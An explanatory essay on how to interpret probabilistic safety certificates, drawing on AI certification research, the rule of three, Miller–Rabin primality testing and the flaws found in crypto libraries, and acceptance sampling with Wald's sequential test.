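# Deciding whether to deploy a system when its safety certificate is only probabilistic

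## What a probabilistic safety certificate says

A safety certificate is a statement that a system meets a specified safety requirement. Regulators ask for something similar before an aircraft or a medicine goes into use, and they are beginning to do the same for AI systems. The verifier is whatever examines the system, such as a program that checks a mathematical proof or a laboratory that runs ten thousand trials, and these produce different kinds of certificate. A deterministic certificate states that the requirement holds in every case its assumptions cover. A probabilistic certificate states that the requirement holds with a given probability, or that the failure rate is below a given limit with a given confidence.

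The user of a deterministic safety certificate only has to judge whether its assumptions are true. With a probabilistic certificate, the user must also decide how high a probability of failure to accept and how much uncertainty about that probability to accept. No theorem can settle these two questions, because the answers depend on how much harm a failure or a delay would cause. Economists have developed this calculation furthest for drug approval.

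### The limit, the confidence and the domain

A hypothetical certificate for a chatbot might state that, in conversations like last month's, the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice at most 3 times in 10,000, with 95% confidence. The failure-rate limit, δ, is 3 in 10,000 per conversation (other certificates count per hour, mile or year). The 95% confidence level means that the method used to calculate the bound gives a correct bound 95% of the time. The operating domain, "conversations like last month's", is the set of conditions for which the certificate is valid.

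The limit and the confidence are easy to run together, since both are probabilities. Statisticians keep them apart in the phrase "probably approximately correct", or PAC, where "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the limit. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives a formal example for machines that move in steps under random disturbance. With confidence at least 1 − β, for at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of starting states, the chance of being in the safe region after the next step is at least 1 − α₂. Set both α's to 1%, and one starting state in a hundred may have no protection at all. (The paper writes δ for what is β here. Many papers do, so it pays to check which probability the letter stands for.)

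The domain matters because a failure rate is an average over inputs. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write it as a sum:

failure rate = Σₓ fail(x) · O(x)

Here fail(x) is 1 if the system fails on input x and 0 otherwise, and O(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. The failure rate depends on O, so it can change even when the system does not. Suppose the chatbot fails on one in a hundred questions about drug doses and on nothing else. If dose questions make up 1% of its traffic, it fails on one in 10,000 questions. In a hospital pharmacy where every question is about doses, it fails on one in a hundred.

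Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, measured an effect of this sort. Eleven small models answered multiple-choice questions when their stated confidence was above a threshold and passed the rest to a person. With thresholds chosen to keep errors under 20% on school science questions, the error rate exceeded that limit by up to 30.6 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Certificates for language models therefore tend to list conditions that must not change. The certificate in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) is for models that judge the output of other models. It assumes that the judged model's weights, decoding procedure, system prompt and prompt distribution stay the same between certification and deployment. Strictly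 speaking, an operator who edits the system prompt no longer has a valid certificate and must compute a new one.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

For AI, the choice between proof and probability comes up most plainly in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues. The paper proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

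When a critic took this for a promise of zero failures, Agustin Martinez Suñe replied on an internet forum that probability can enter in two places. The specification may itself be an upper bound on the probability of harm. The verifier may also fall anywhere on a spectrum. A formal proof of the bound, which a proof checker could confirm, would be very powerful, but a procedure that computes the bound with known rates of convergence would also count. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise groups together systems guaranteed to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability.

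A probability in the specification differs from a probability in the verifier. A proof that a machine causes harm with probability below one in a million is a deterministic certificate, even though the machine behaves randomly. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) present both kinds of bound. They consider how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a single fixed prompt, as judged by a separate classifier or a person. The standard method draws sample answers and computes a 99% confidence interval for that probability. In one of their runs, none of the sampled answers was harmful, and the lower end of the interval was zero.

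One method uses the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of the distinct harmful answers that a search has found gives a lower bound on the true probability of harm. This bound is certain, so it has no confidence level. It can justify rejecting a system but never approving it. To approve a system, an operator needs an upper bound, which still comes from sampling.

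Bensalem and colleagues expect much the same of machine learning generally, so they prefer statistical guarantees. Traditional verification methods already struggle with programs of a few thousand lines, and modern neural networks have millions or billions of neurons. Failures in these networks are also so easy to find that a perfect model for a real task seems unlikely.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the agenda since 2024. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency dropped a plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would soon have most of the needed abilities. By May 2026 the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, also judged it less likely that countries would agree in time to deploy powerful AI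 only through verified "gatekeepers". The programme now mainly funds tools for modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application.

### What a proof takes for granted

Ammann observes that as AI agents take over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Two incidents from 2026 involving Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, show what problems can go unnoticed there.

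The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. One of the main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte. Another agent then tested the program on malformed inputs in 105 million runs and found no memory errors in the proved code. But a crafted 156-byte file could overflow a buffer in Lean's runtime, the unverified software that every Lean program runs on. A file of the same size could also crash the part of the program that reads archive headers, which nobody had proved anything about.

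The second incident came closer to the checker itself. The security firm Trail of Bits found that one of Lean's string functions returned an empty string according to its logical definition and the full text according to its compiled code. This mismatch gives a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, and the firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses it to derive Fermat's Last Theorem. The core of the checker was sound. The method worked only for proofs that also trust the compiler, and Lean lists that trust among a proof's axioms on request. Lean's developers fixed the flaw within five days.

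The newsletter Computer Things rates a faulty prover as far less likely than any other way for verified code to go wrong. A more likely problem is a proof of the wrong property. The newsletter gives the example of a function named "inc", for increment, that subtracts one but is still provably correct, because nobody specified that it should add one.

So a deterministic certificate for a real system also leaves some chance of failure, but nobody has quantified it. This limits how useful a very small probability bound is. An operator might have a proof that the probability of harm is below one in a billion, but also think there is a one in a thousand chance that the world model is badly wrong. Unless the operator knows something about how the system behaves in that case, their estimate of the probability of harm should be closer to one in a thousand.

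### What a clean run of tests supports

Without a proof, the evidence is often a run of tests in which nothing went wrong. Let p be the unknown failure rate, and suppose that the tests are independent draws from the operating domain. Each test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, so n of them in a row come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Now find the rate at which a run that good would be a 5% fluke:

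(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system's true failure rate were above 3/n, it would get through n trials without a failure less than one time in twenty. This is the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence, which doctors know as the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons, who might otherwise call a technique safe because no patient has yet been harmed. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which splits the permitted error between its two ends and so gives about 3.7 at 95%. A single failure in the n trials raises the one-sided 95% figure from 3 to about 4.7.

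Ten thousand tests without a failure support an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. At a million uses a day, that allows up to 300 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the tester would need three million tests without a failure.

The figure of 300 failures a day is an upper bound and a poor forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious bounds can backfire when used in later decisions. Suppose the current system fails 2 times in 10,000, and a replacement has passed 10,000 tests without a failure. The replacement looks worse if judged only by its upper bound of 3 failures in 10,000. But a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely gives about an 86% chance that the replacement is better. At a million uses a day, its expected number of failures is about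 100 a day.

The problem is that the forecast depends on the choice of prior. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, gives 50 failures a day on the same evidence. Winkler and colleagues note that such supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting advice, and recommend a prior based on what people know about the system. That seems right when there is a long record of similar systems. Without such a record, the prior is mostly opinion, and an operator does better to report the bound and the forecast separately.

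### Why a pass is not the probability of safety

Regulators often see only the verdict, pass or fail. Suppose a verifier passes 1% of unsafe systems (false passes) and fails 5% of safe ones (false fails). The regulator needs to know what share of passed systems are unsafe, which also depends on how many of the submitted systems are unsafe. A 1% false-pass rate therefore doesn't mean that a passed system is 99% likely to be safe. The counts for 10,000 submissions are as follows.

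| Unsafe systems submitted | Unsafe systems that pass | Safe systems that pass | Chance that a passed system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 10 | 8,550 | 0.12% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 50 | 4,750 | 1.04% |
| 9,900 (99%) | 99 | 95 | 51% |

The verifier is the same in every row. For a mature product, past inspections give a fair idea of which row applies. For a new kind of AI system, there may be no evidence for choosing a row, and two people who agree about the verifier can then have estimates of the system's risk that differ by a factor of several hundred.

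False fails also do harm, and strict procedures with small samples produce many of them. Shen's method required 95% confidence that the error rate was below 20%, based on 200 questions per task. It certified 3 of 22 combinations of model and task. Gemma 3 12B, one of the models it did not certify, later got 10.8% of the science test questions wrong.

The table's figures also apply only if the verifier checks each system once. If the verifier's errors are independent across attempts, a developer who keeps resubmitting the same unsafe system has a 1% chance of passing each time, and a 63% chance of passing at least once in a hundred attempts.

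### Combining many checks

Small chances of error add up when a safety argument rests on many checks. If each of 100 independent checks has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one error is about 63%. The usual remedy is to use the union bound, by which the chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the separate chances. To keep the total within 1%, each of the 100 checks can have an error chance of at most 0.01%. The bound holds even if the checks are not independent, and errors that tend to occur together make the chance of at least one error smaller.

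Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra tests than it might seem. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 4,600 tests with no failures at 99% confidence, and about 9,200 at 99.99%. Making the permitted error a hundred times smaller only doubles the number of tests, because that number grows logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks.

The union bound also applies when someone tries many versions of a system and keeps the best, since the best result is partly due to luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) deals with language models that screen out malicious requests. Its method generates N versions of the screening instructions, computes a bound for each, and applies the union bound over all N, so that the guarantee still holds for the version chosen. Without that step, the guarantee covers less than it appears to.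 *ProCerDCL* (2026), a tool for checking whether a compiler's optimisations alter a neural network's behaviour, uses up some permitted error at each probe of a search and offers no guarantee for the search as a whole. Its documentation states this and adds that even a "yes" permits rare violations.

Adding separate bounds together can also greatly overstate the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that when analysts combine several rule-of-three bounds, the pessimism compounds beyond the stated 5%. Suppose 10,000 tests each check for ten kinds of failure and find none. The upper limit for each kind is 3 in 10,000, so the ten limits sum to 30 in 10,000. But since no test found a failure of any kind, the limit for all ten together is still 3 in 10,000.

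The discussion so far covers safety arguments in which any one error does harm. When harm requires several safeguards to fail at once, analysts can multiply the failure rates to get a very small number, but only if the safeguards fail independently. Common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards, is a persistent concern in the analysis of nuclear reactors.

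## Primality tests for encryption keys

In primality testing, multiplying small probabilities is legitimate, and operators rely on the result as if it were a proof. An RSA key, which computers use to sign messages, depends on two secret prime numbers, p and q, each at least 1,024 bits (about 308 digits) long. The owner publishes their product, and the key is secure only while nobody else can factor it. To find p, a computer tests random odd numbers of the right length, about one in 355 of which is prime, until one passes. The safety requirement is that the chosen number is prime, and the usual verifier is the Miller–Rabin test, which occasionally passes a composite number (a product of smaller ones).

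### One round of the test

The test uses two facts about a prime w. First, if w does not divide b, then b^(w−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by w, which is Fermat's little theorem. Second, if the square of a number leaves remainder 1, the number itself must leave remainder 1 or w − 1 (in effect, −1). NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US standard also known as FIPS 186-5, sets out a round in these steps:

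1. Write w − 1 as 2^a · m, where m is odd.
2. Pick a random base b between 2 and w − 2.
3. Compute z, the remainder of b^m on division by w. If z is 1 or w − 1, w passes the round.
4. Otherwise, square z up to a − 1 times, taking the remainder each time. If w − 1 appears, w passes.
5. If w − 1 never appears, w is composite.

For example, w = 561 is 3 × 11 × 17. Since 560 = 2⁴ × 35, the computer starts from b³⁵. With b = 2, the remainders are 263, 166, 67 and 1. So 67 is a square root of 1 other than 1 or −1, which means 561 can't be prime. A test that used only Fermat's theorem would not have shown this with b = 2, because 561 satisfies the theorem for every base that shares no factor with it.

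A prime passes every round, so there are no false fails. A false pass happens when the random base doesn't reveal that a number is composite. Louis Monier and Michael Rabin proved that this happens for at most a quarter of the bases.

The example w = 8,911 = 7 × 19 × 67 shows where the quarter comes from. Here w − 1 = 2 × 4,455, so the round only checks whether b⁴⁴⁵⁵ leaves remainder 1 or −1 when divided by 8,911. For any base b that shares no factor with 8,911, b⁴⁴⁵⁵ leaves remainder 1 or −1 when divided by each of 7, 19 and 67. The eight combinations of signs are equally common. The number passes only if all three signs agree, which happens in two of the eight combinations.

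A number with more prime factors has more combinations and passes less often. With two prime factors the signs agree half the time, but no such number satisfies Fermat's theorem for every base, and at least half of the bases fail for that reason alone. (Powers of a single prime need a separate argument.)

A composite number passes t rounds of the Miller–Rabin test with probability at most (1/4)^t if each round uses a fresh random base. For 50 rounds that is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. If people generate ten billion RSA keys this way, rejecting about 350 composites for each prime, then by the union bound the chance that any key uses a composite in place of a prime is below one in 10¹⁷.

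### Randomness in the test and in the world

A chatbot's measured failure rate depends on which questions users ask, so it holds only while that mix stays the same. In the Miller–Rabin test, the number being tested is fixed and the randomness comes from the tester's choice of bases. A failure rate is the sum of fail(x) · O(x) over all inputs x, where O(x) is the probability of meeting x. Here fail(x) is the chance that the test wrongly passes x, which is at most 4⁻ᵗ for every x when the tester uses t random bases. The failure rate is therefore at most 4⁻ᵗ whatever O is, so the operating domain includes numbers that an attacker has chosen.

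Repeating the test works because each new base is an independent chance to expose a composite, whereas a chatbot that gets a question wrong may well get it wrong again. The tester can therefore make the error rate as low as needed by running more rounds.

Software draws its bases from a pseudorandom generator, so the bound still depends on one assumption, that nobody who chooses w can predict them. This is easier to ensure than an assumption about future users, because the operator controls the generator.

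### The error targets in FIPS 186-5

NIST requires far fewer than 50 rounds when operators generate their own RSA primes. The last column below shows how many rounds the 1/4 bound would require for a number of unknown origin.

| Length of p and q | Target error probability | NIST's minimum for random candidates | Rounds for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 4 | 50 |
| 1,024 bits | 2⁻¹¹² | 5 | 56 |
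| 1,536 bits | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 3 | 50 |
| 1,536 bits | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 4 | 64 |
| 2,048 bits | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2 | 50 |
| 2,048 bits | 2⁻¹⁴⁴ | 4 | 72 |

The round counts are low because numbers like 8,911, which pass for nearly a quarter of bases, are very rare among large random numbers. *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing* (Massimo and Paterson, 2020) puts the probability that a random 1,024-bit composite passes one round below 2⁻⁴². NIST asks for four rounds to reach 2⁻¹⁰⁰, even though multiplying the single-round probabilities would put three rounds below 2⁻¹²⁶. That multiplication is invalid because the rounds are independent only for a given number. When the number is chosen at random, a composite that has passed one round is more likely to be one of the rare ones that pass for many bases, and so is more likely to pass the next round too.

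NIST also warns that "error probability" can mean either the chance that a composite number passes the test or the chance that a number that has passed is composite. Someone generating a key usually cares about the second, which depends on how common primes are among the candidates, a base rate known from number theory.

NIST sets the targets by comparing them with other risks. An RSA key made from two 1,024-bit primes has a "security strength" of 112 bits, meaning that the best known attack takes about 2¹¹² steps, so NIST sets the matching target error probability at 2⁻¹¹². It keeps 2⁻¹⁰⁰ as an option for all lengths because people have often used that figure and it may be acceptable for many applications.

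NIST also considers how much harm an error would do. A composite number in an RSA key would affect one user, who would soon notice because signatures made with the key would almost certainly fail to verify. An error in parameters shared by a group of users would be worse, though at these probabilities the difference hardly changes the decision.

### Composites that software accepted

NIST's low counts are valid only for numbers chosen at random, so the test's reliability again depends on how the number was produced. This matters when someone else supplies the number. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, two computers agree on a secret over a public channel, using a large prime that one of them, or a third party, may have supplied. If the supposed prime is a composite of the right form, an eavesdropper can work out the secret. *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) examined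 how widely used software libraries would handle such numbers.

OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source cryptographic library, chose its bases properly but ran too few rounds. By default it ran only two on numbers of 1,300 bits or more, because the error rate is low for random candidates, and its documentation gave an error rate below 2⁻⁸⁰. Albrecht and colleagues used numbers of the form (2x + 1)(4x + 1), with x odd and both factors prime, which pass a round with a random base about a quarter of the time. A 2,048-bit number of this form passed OpenSSL's test with probability 1/16. An attacker whose number is rejected may be able to send it again, and after 16 attempts the chance of at least one acceptance is about 64%.

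In GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, the bases were predictable. Its random number generator started from the same state every time, so the bases depended only on the number under test. This let the researchers search for a composite that would pass with those bases. After the equivalent of almost four years on a single processor core, they found a 1,024-bit composite that passed all 15 rounds, the minimum that GMP's documentation recommended. With randomly chosen bases, its chance of passing would have been below one in a billion by the 1/4 bound.

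Other libraries took their bases from a fixed list. The JavaScript library JSBN picked them at random from the primes below 1,000, and the researchers built a composite that passes the test for every one of those primes, so extra rounds can't detect it. The blog post *Apple primes* discusses a similar weakness in Apple's corecrypto library.

Composites have turned up in real software too. In 2016 the developers of socat, a data-transfer tool popular with security professionals, announced that the 1,024-bit "prime" in its code was not prime. They didn't know how it had been chosen and could not rule out a deliberate trapdoor.

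A composite number that passed a primality test did not always make an attack possible. OpenSSL also required (p − 1)/2 to be prime in Diffie–Hellman exchanges, and Albrecht and colleagues could not build a harmful number that met both conditions. Steven Galbraith, Massimo and Paterson later built one, with what they call a non-trivial success rate. OpenSSL had been checking Diffie–Hellman parameters with its default number of rounds, which was unsuitable for that purpose.

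The mathematics was correct throughout. In OpenSSL's case, the problem was that the project had not stated which inputs its test was meant for. Kurt Roeckx, one of its developers, acknowledged in *Is this still relevant to OpenSSL?* (2018) that the project had not properly documented how many rounds untrusted numbers need. OpenBSD's manual page *BN GENCB call.3* has the kind of wording that was needed. It gives error rates "for random input" and states that a number from an untrusted source needs many more checks.

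A warning only helps people who read it, so Massimo and Paterson proposed removing the choice of settings. Their function takes only the number as input and always runs 64 rounds with random bases, which limits the probability of error to 2⁻¹²⁸ wherever the number came from. Generating a 1,024-bit prime becomes 35–45% slower. The slowdown is no greater because most composites fail in the first round, so the computer runs all 64 only when it reaches a prime. OpenSSL adopted the proposal, and its current manual page, *BN_GENERATE_PRIME(3ssl)*, specifies at least 64 rounds, or 128 for numbers above 2,048 bits.

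Massimo and Paterson also considered the Baillie–PSW test, which combines one Miller–Rabin round in base 2 with a Lucas test. Albrecht and colleagues had recommended it because nobody has found a composite that passes it. But nobody has proved a limit on its errors, and a heuristic argument suggests that infinitely many composites pass. Massimo and Paterson therefore preferred the test with a proven error rate. That seems right for untrusted numbers, since the absence of known failures is weak evidence about what a determined attacker might construct.

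### What a proof of primality would add

Some tests leave no mathematical chance of error. The AKS test, which Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published in 2004, determines whether any number is prime in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its number of digits. Albrecht and colleagues describe such deterministic tests as slow and rarely used in practice.

Another option is the test Gary Miller published in 1975, before Rabin added random bases. It runs the same rounds on a fixed list of bases. Eric Bach later showed that every composite n fails for some base up to 2(ln n)² if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds. The hypothesis, which concerns functions that describe how the primes are distributed, has been unproved for decades.

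On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Anthropic's AI system Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). It also covers the generalized hypothesis that Miller's test needs, so the test now gives a deterministic certificate.

JSBN's fixed list failed because it was too short, but the certificate needs a list long enough to catch every composite, which takes much more computation than testing 50 random bases. For a 1,024-bit number, ln n is about 710, so the list has about a million bases, 20,000 times as many. Bach's argument needs only the prime bases, about 79,000 of them, but that is still nearly 1,600 times as many as the random test uses.

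Operators who want a proof can get one with less computation by building the prime so that the proof comes with it. NIST describes a method, due to John Shawe-Taylor, that starts from a small prime and repeatedly doubles its length. Given a prime c₀, the computer tries numbers of the form c = 2t·c₀ + 1. It picks a base a, computes z = a^(2t), and checks that z^c₀ leaves remainder 1 when divided by c and that z − 1 shares no factor with c. If both hold, every prime factor of c must be larger than c₀. Since c₀ is larger than the square root of c, c cannot have two such factors, so it is prime. Six doublings take an 18-bit prime to 1,024 bits.

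The deterministic method still uses random numbers. ISO/IEC's *Information security — Prime number generation* (2020) explains that "deterministic" means only that the output is certain to be correct. NIST accepts both provable and probable primes for RSA keys.

An operator would gain very little by switching to Miller's test. In *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (Key Material, 2026), Sophie Schmieg sums up the new proof's effect on cryptography as "nothing at all". Miller's test doesn't need unpredictable bases, so it would have prevented the failure in GMP. But anyone generating an RSA key needs a good random number generator anyway, because an attacker who can predict its output can work out the primes.

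The remaining benefit is removing an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is tiny compared with the chance that a key goes wrong in some other way. Suppose a memory fault has a one in a trillion chance of changing a digit of the prime after the test. That chance is about a billion billion times larger than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and it is the same whichever test the operator used.

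## Acceptance sampling of manufactured goods

Buyers of manufactured goods often can't test every item. Testing a bullet destroys it, and checking every part in a large delivery may cost more than the faulty ones would. In acceptance sampling, the buyer tests a random sample from a batch, or lot, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result. A bad lot can pass by chance, as a composite number can pass a primality test, but here the probability is usually about one in ten.

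Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed acceptance sampling at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s. They published it in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) and added working tables in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941). The US military used it to test bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but testing none could have led to disaster in battle, according to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* Bell staff helped write the wartime sampling plans, which grew into Military Standard 105, according to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982). The military later withdrew the standard, but the international standard ISO 2859-1 descends from it, according to Quality Magazine. The third edition of ISO 2859-1 came out in January 2026.

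### The operating characteristic curve

A simple plan consists of a sample size n and an acceptance number c, the largest number of defects in the sample with which the lot still passes. If a fraction p of a large lot is defective, the number of defects in the sample follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that the lot passes is

P(pass) = Σ [n! / (d!(n − d)!)] · p^d · (1 − p)^(n−d), summed over d = 0, 1, …, c

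The operating characteristic curve plots this chance against p. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through the calculation for a sample of 52. For the plan "test 132 items and accept the lot if at most 3 are defective", the curve goes through these points:

| True share of defective items | Chance that the lot passes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95.6% |
| 2% | 72.8% |
| 3% | 43.8% |
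| 4% | 22.2% |
| 5% | 9.9% |
| 6% | 4.0% |

So the plan rejects 4.4% of lots that are 1% defective and accepts 9.9% of lots that are 5% defective. (The Poisson approximation, which is easier to calculate by hand, gives 4.5% and 10.5%.)

Two points on the curve are enough to determine a plan. Suppose the producer wants lots that are 1% defective to fail at most 5% of the time, and the buyer wants lots that are 5% defective to pass at most 10% of the time. Testing 45 items and allowing no defective ones meets the buyer's requirement, but 36% of lots that are 1% defective would fail. Raising c, the number of defective items allowed, to 1, 2 and 3 means testing 77, 105 and 132 items to protect the buyer equally well, and the share of these lots that fail drops to 18%, 9% and 4.4%. The plan with 132 items is the first to meet both requirements.

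Dodge and Romig fixed only the buyer's risk in advance, at 10%, because they had found that value the most useful in practice, and then chose the plan that needed the least inspection. Economists have since derived such error rates for drugs from the losses on each side. In one of Dodge and Romig's examples, lots contain 1,000 pieces, the buyer will tolerate 3% defective, and normal production is 0.45% defective. If the plan samples 75 pieces and allows no defects, 29% of normal lots fail and the rest of each failed lot must be checked, so an average of 340 pieces per lot are inspected. Sampling 170 pieces and allowing up to two defects reduces the average to 205, the minimum.

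Checking every piece in the lots that fail, and replacing the bad ones, gives the buyer a second guarantee, which limits the average share of defective goods that reach the buyer. Few defects get through when incoming lots are very good, or when they are so bad that most fail and have their defects replaced. With the 132-item plan, the worst case is a supplier whose lots are a little over 2% defective, and then about 1.5% of the goods that reach the buyer are defective on average. The buyer therefore doesn't need to know how many bad lots the supplier sends, which is the kind of information a regulator lacks when judging a new kind of AI system. But the 1.5% is an average over many lots, so a particular lot that passed may be much worse. The guarantee also depends on checking and repairing the lots that fail, which is impossible if testing destroys the goods.

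### Wald's sequential test

Often the first few dozen items make the outcome fairly clear. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) retells how this observation led to a new kind of test. W. Allen Wallis, who directed a wartime statistics group at Columbia University, heard from an officer that trials of new ordnance used thousands of rounds when an experienced observer could sometimes judge the result after a few hundred. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman suspected that the mathematics was beyond them, so they took the idea of stopping early to Abraham Wald. Wald first guessed that such tests would be less powerful than existing ones, but the next day he phoned to say that they were more powerful and that he knew how to construct them.

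Wald's test compares two hypotheses, here that 1% of the lot is defective and that 5% is. After inspecting each item, the inspector updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if 5% of the lot is defective, divided by their probability if 1% is. The ratio starts at 1. A sound item multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and a defective item multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5.

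Testing stops when the ratio reaches one of two boundaries. Armitage's encyclopedia entry *Sequential Analysis* gives them in terms of α, the chance of rejecting a good lot, and β, the chance of accepting a bad one:

- accept the lot if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) = 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105
- reject the lot if the ratio rises to (1 − β)/α = 0.90/0.05 = 18

The lower boundary works because every sequence of results that ends in acceptance is at most 0.105 times as probable for a bad lot as for a good one. A bad lot's total chance of acceptance is therefore at most 0.105 times a good lot's, so if good lots pass about 95% of the time, bad lots pass at most about 10% of the time. The upper boundary works the same way.

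With these boundaries, a lot passes after 55 sound items in a row. If the inspector finds one defect, the lot can't pass until the 95th item, and if two of the first nine items are defective, it is rejected. The test needs about 85 items on average for a lot that is 1% defective and about 71 for one that is 5% defective, compared with 132 for the fixed plan. Most of the real saving is on good lots, because an inspector using the fixed plan can also stop at the fourth defect, and would then test about 77 items from a bad lot.

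Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer items on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. For very good lots, the reduction in items inspected can reach 85%, according to ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017). But inspectors can't know in advance how many items a test will need. If a lot's quality lies between the two hypotheses, the likelihood ratio can stay between the decision boundaries for a long time, so ISO's plans cap the number of items and account for the cap when calculating the error rates.

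### Testing until something passes

A plan's error rates hold only if the inspector follows it as written. ISO's sequential standard requires the inspector to choose the type of plan before inspecting a lot and forbids switching partway, because a choice that depends on the results so far could drastically change the chance of acceptance.

Resubmitting a rejected lot can do even more damage. Suppose a bad lot has a 10% chance of passing and the supplier can resubmit it, with a fresh sample each time. The chance that it passes within five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and within 22 attempts it is 90%. Extra attempts raise the chance of accepting a bad lot because it has to pass only once, unlike a composite number in a primality test, which has to pass every round.

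The same thing can happen inside what looks like a single test. A run of 45 sound items is good evidence against a defect rate of 5%, since a lot with that rate would produce such a run only 10% of the time. But if the inspector restarts the count after each defect, a large lot with the same rate will eventually pass, after about 180 items on average.

Dodge and Romig prevented this by having the inspector check every remaining piece of a lot that failed. Their "double sampling" plans allowed a second sample only when the first result was borderline. The inspector then added up the defects from both samples, and the 10% risk applied to the whole procedure.

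Another remedy is to limit the number of submissions and divide the permitted error among them. If a bad lot has a 2% chance of passing on each of five attempts, its overall chance of passing is at most 10%, by the union bound. With at most three defects permitted, each attempt requires a sample of 179 items, compared with 132 for a single attempt with a 10% chance.

A buyer who receives many lots from one supplier can also respond to the supplier's record. Under ISO 2859-1, good results can lead to reduced inspection, and poor results lead to tightened inspection. If quality keeps getting worse, the buyer may stop accepting lots based on samples. Suppose tightened inspection passes a lot with at most one defect in a sample of 132 items, where normal inspection permits three. A supplier whose lots are 2% defective would see the share that pass fall from 73% to 26%. ISO's *Sampling procedures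 for inspection by attributes* (2026) states that the purpose is to put "economic and psychological pressure" on producers to keep up their average quality.

These switching rules work only over a long series of lots. When sampling is for regulatory reasons, ISO therefore recommends plans that control both risks for each lot. Such plans seem the closer model for approving a single AI system, which may have no series of earlier versions comparable enough to learn from.

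### Tests that remain valid at every look

Statisticians have since developed "anytime-valid" tests, whose error rate holds however often the tester looks at the results and whenever the tester decides to stop. Wald's ratio turned upside down gives a simple example. The score starts at 1, and each sound item multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, while each defective item multiplies it by 0.2. If the lot is 5% defective, the average multiplier is

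0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1

For a worse lot, the average is below 1. The score therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, can't go into debt and plays at fair or unfavourable odds. The gambler has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching $10, because a higher chance would make the bets profitable on average. Statisticians call this bound Ville's inequality and a score of this kind an e-value.

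If the buyer accepts the lot only when the score reaches 10, a lot that is 5% defective has at most a 10% chance of ever passing. This limit holds however many times the supplier submits the lot, as long as the score carries over between submissions. A good lot can pass after 56 sound items, one more than in Wald's test.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) applies such tests to a robot while it is moving. The robot's controller uses an imperfect model to predict the effect of each step, and it keeps an extra safety margin in case the prediction is wrong. A large margin makes the robot slow, but a small one may be unsafe. The robot starts with a large margin its designers know is sufficient, and uses the data it collects as it moves to test smaller ones.

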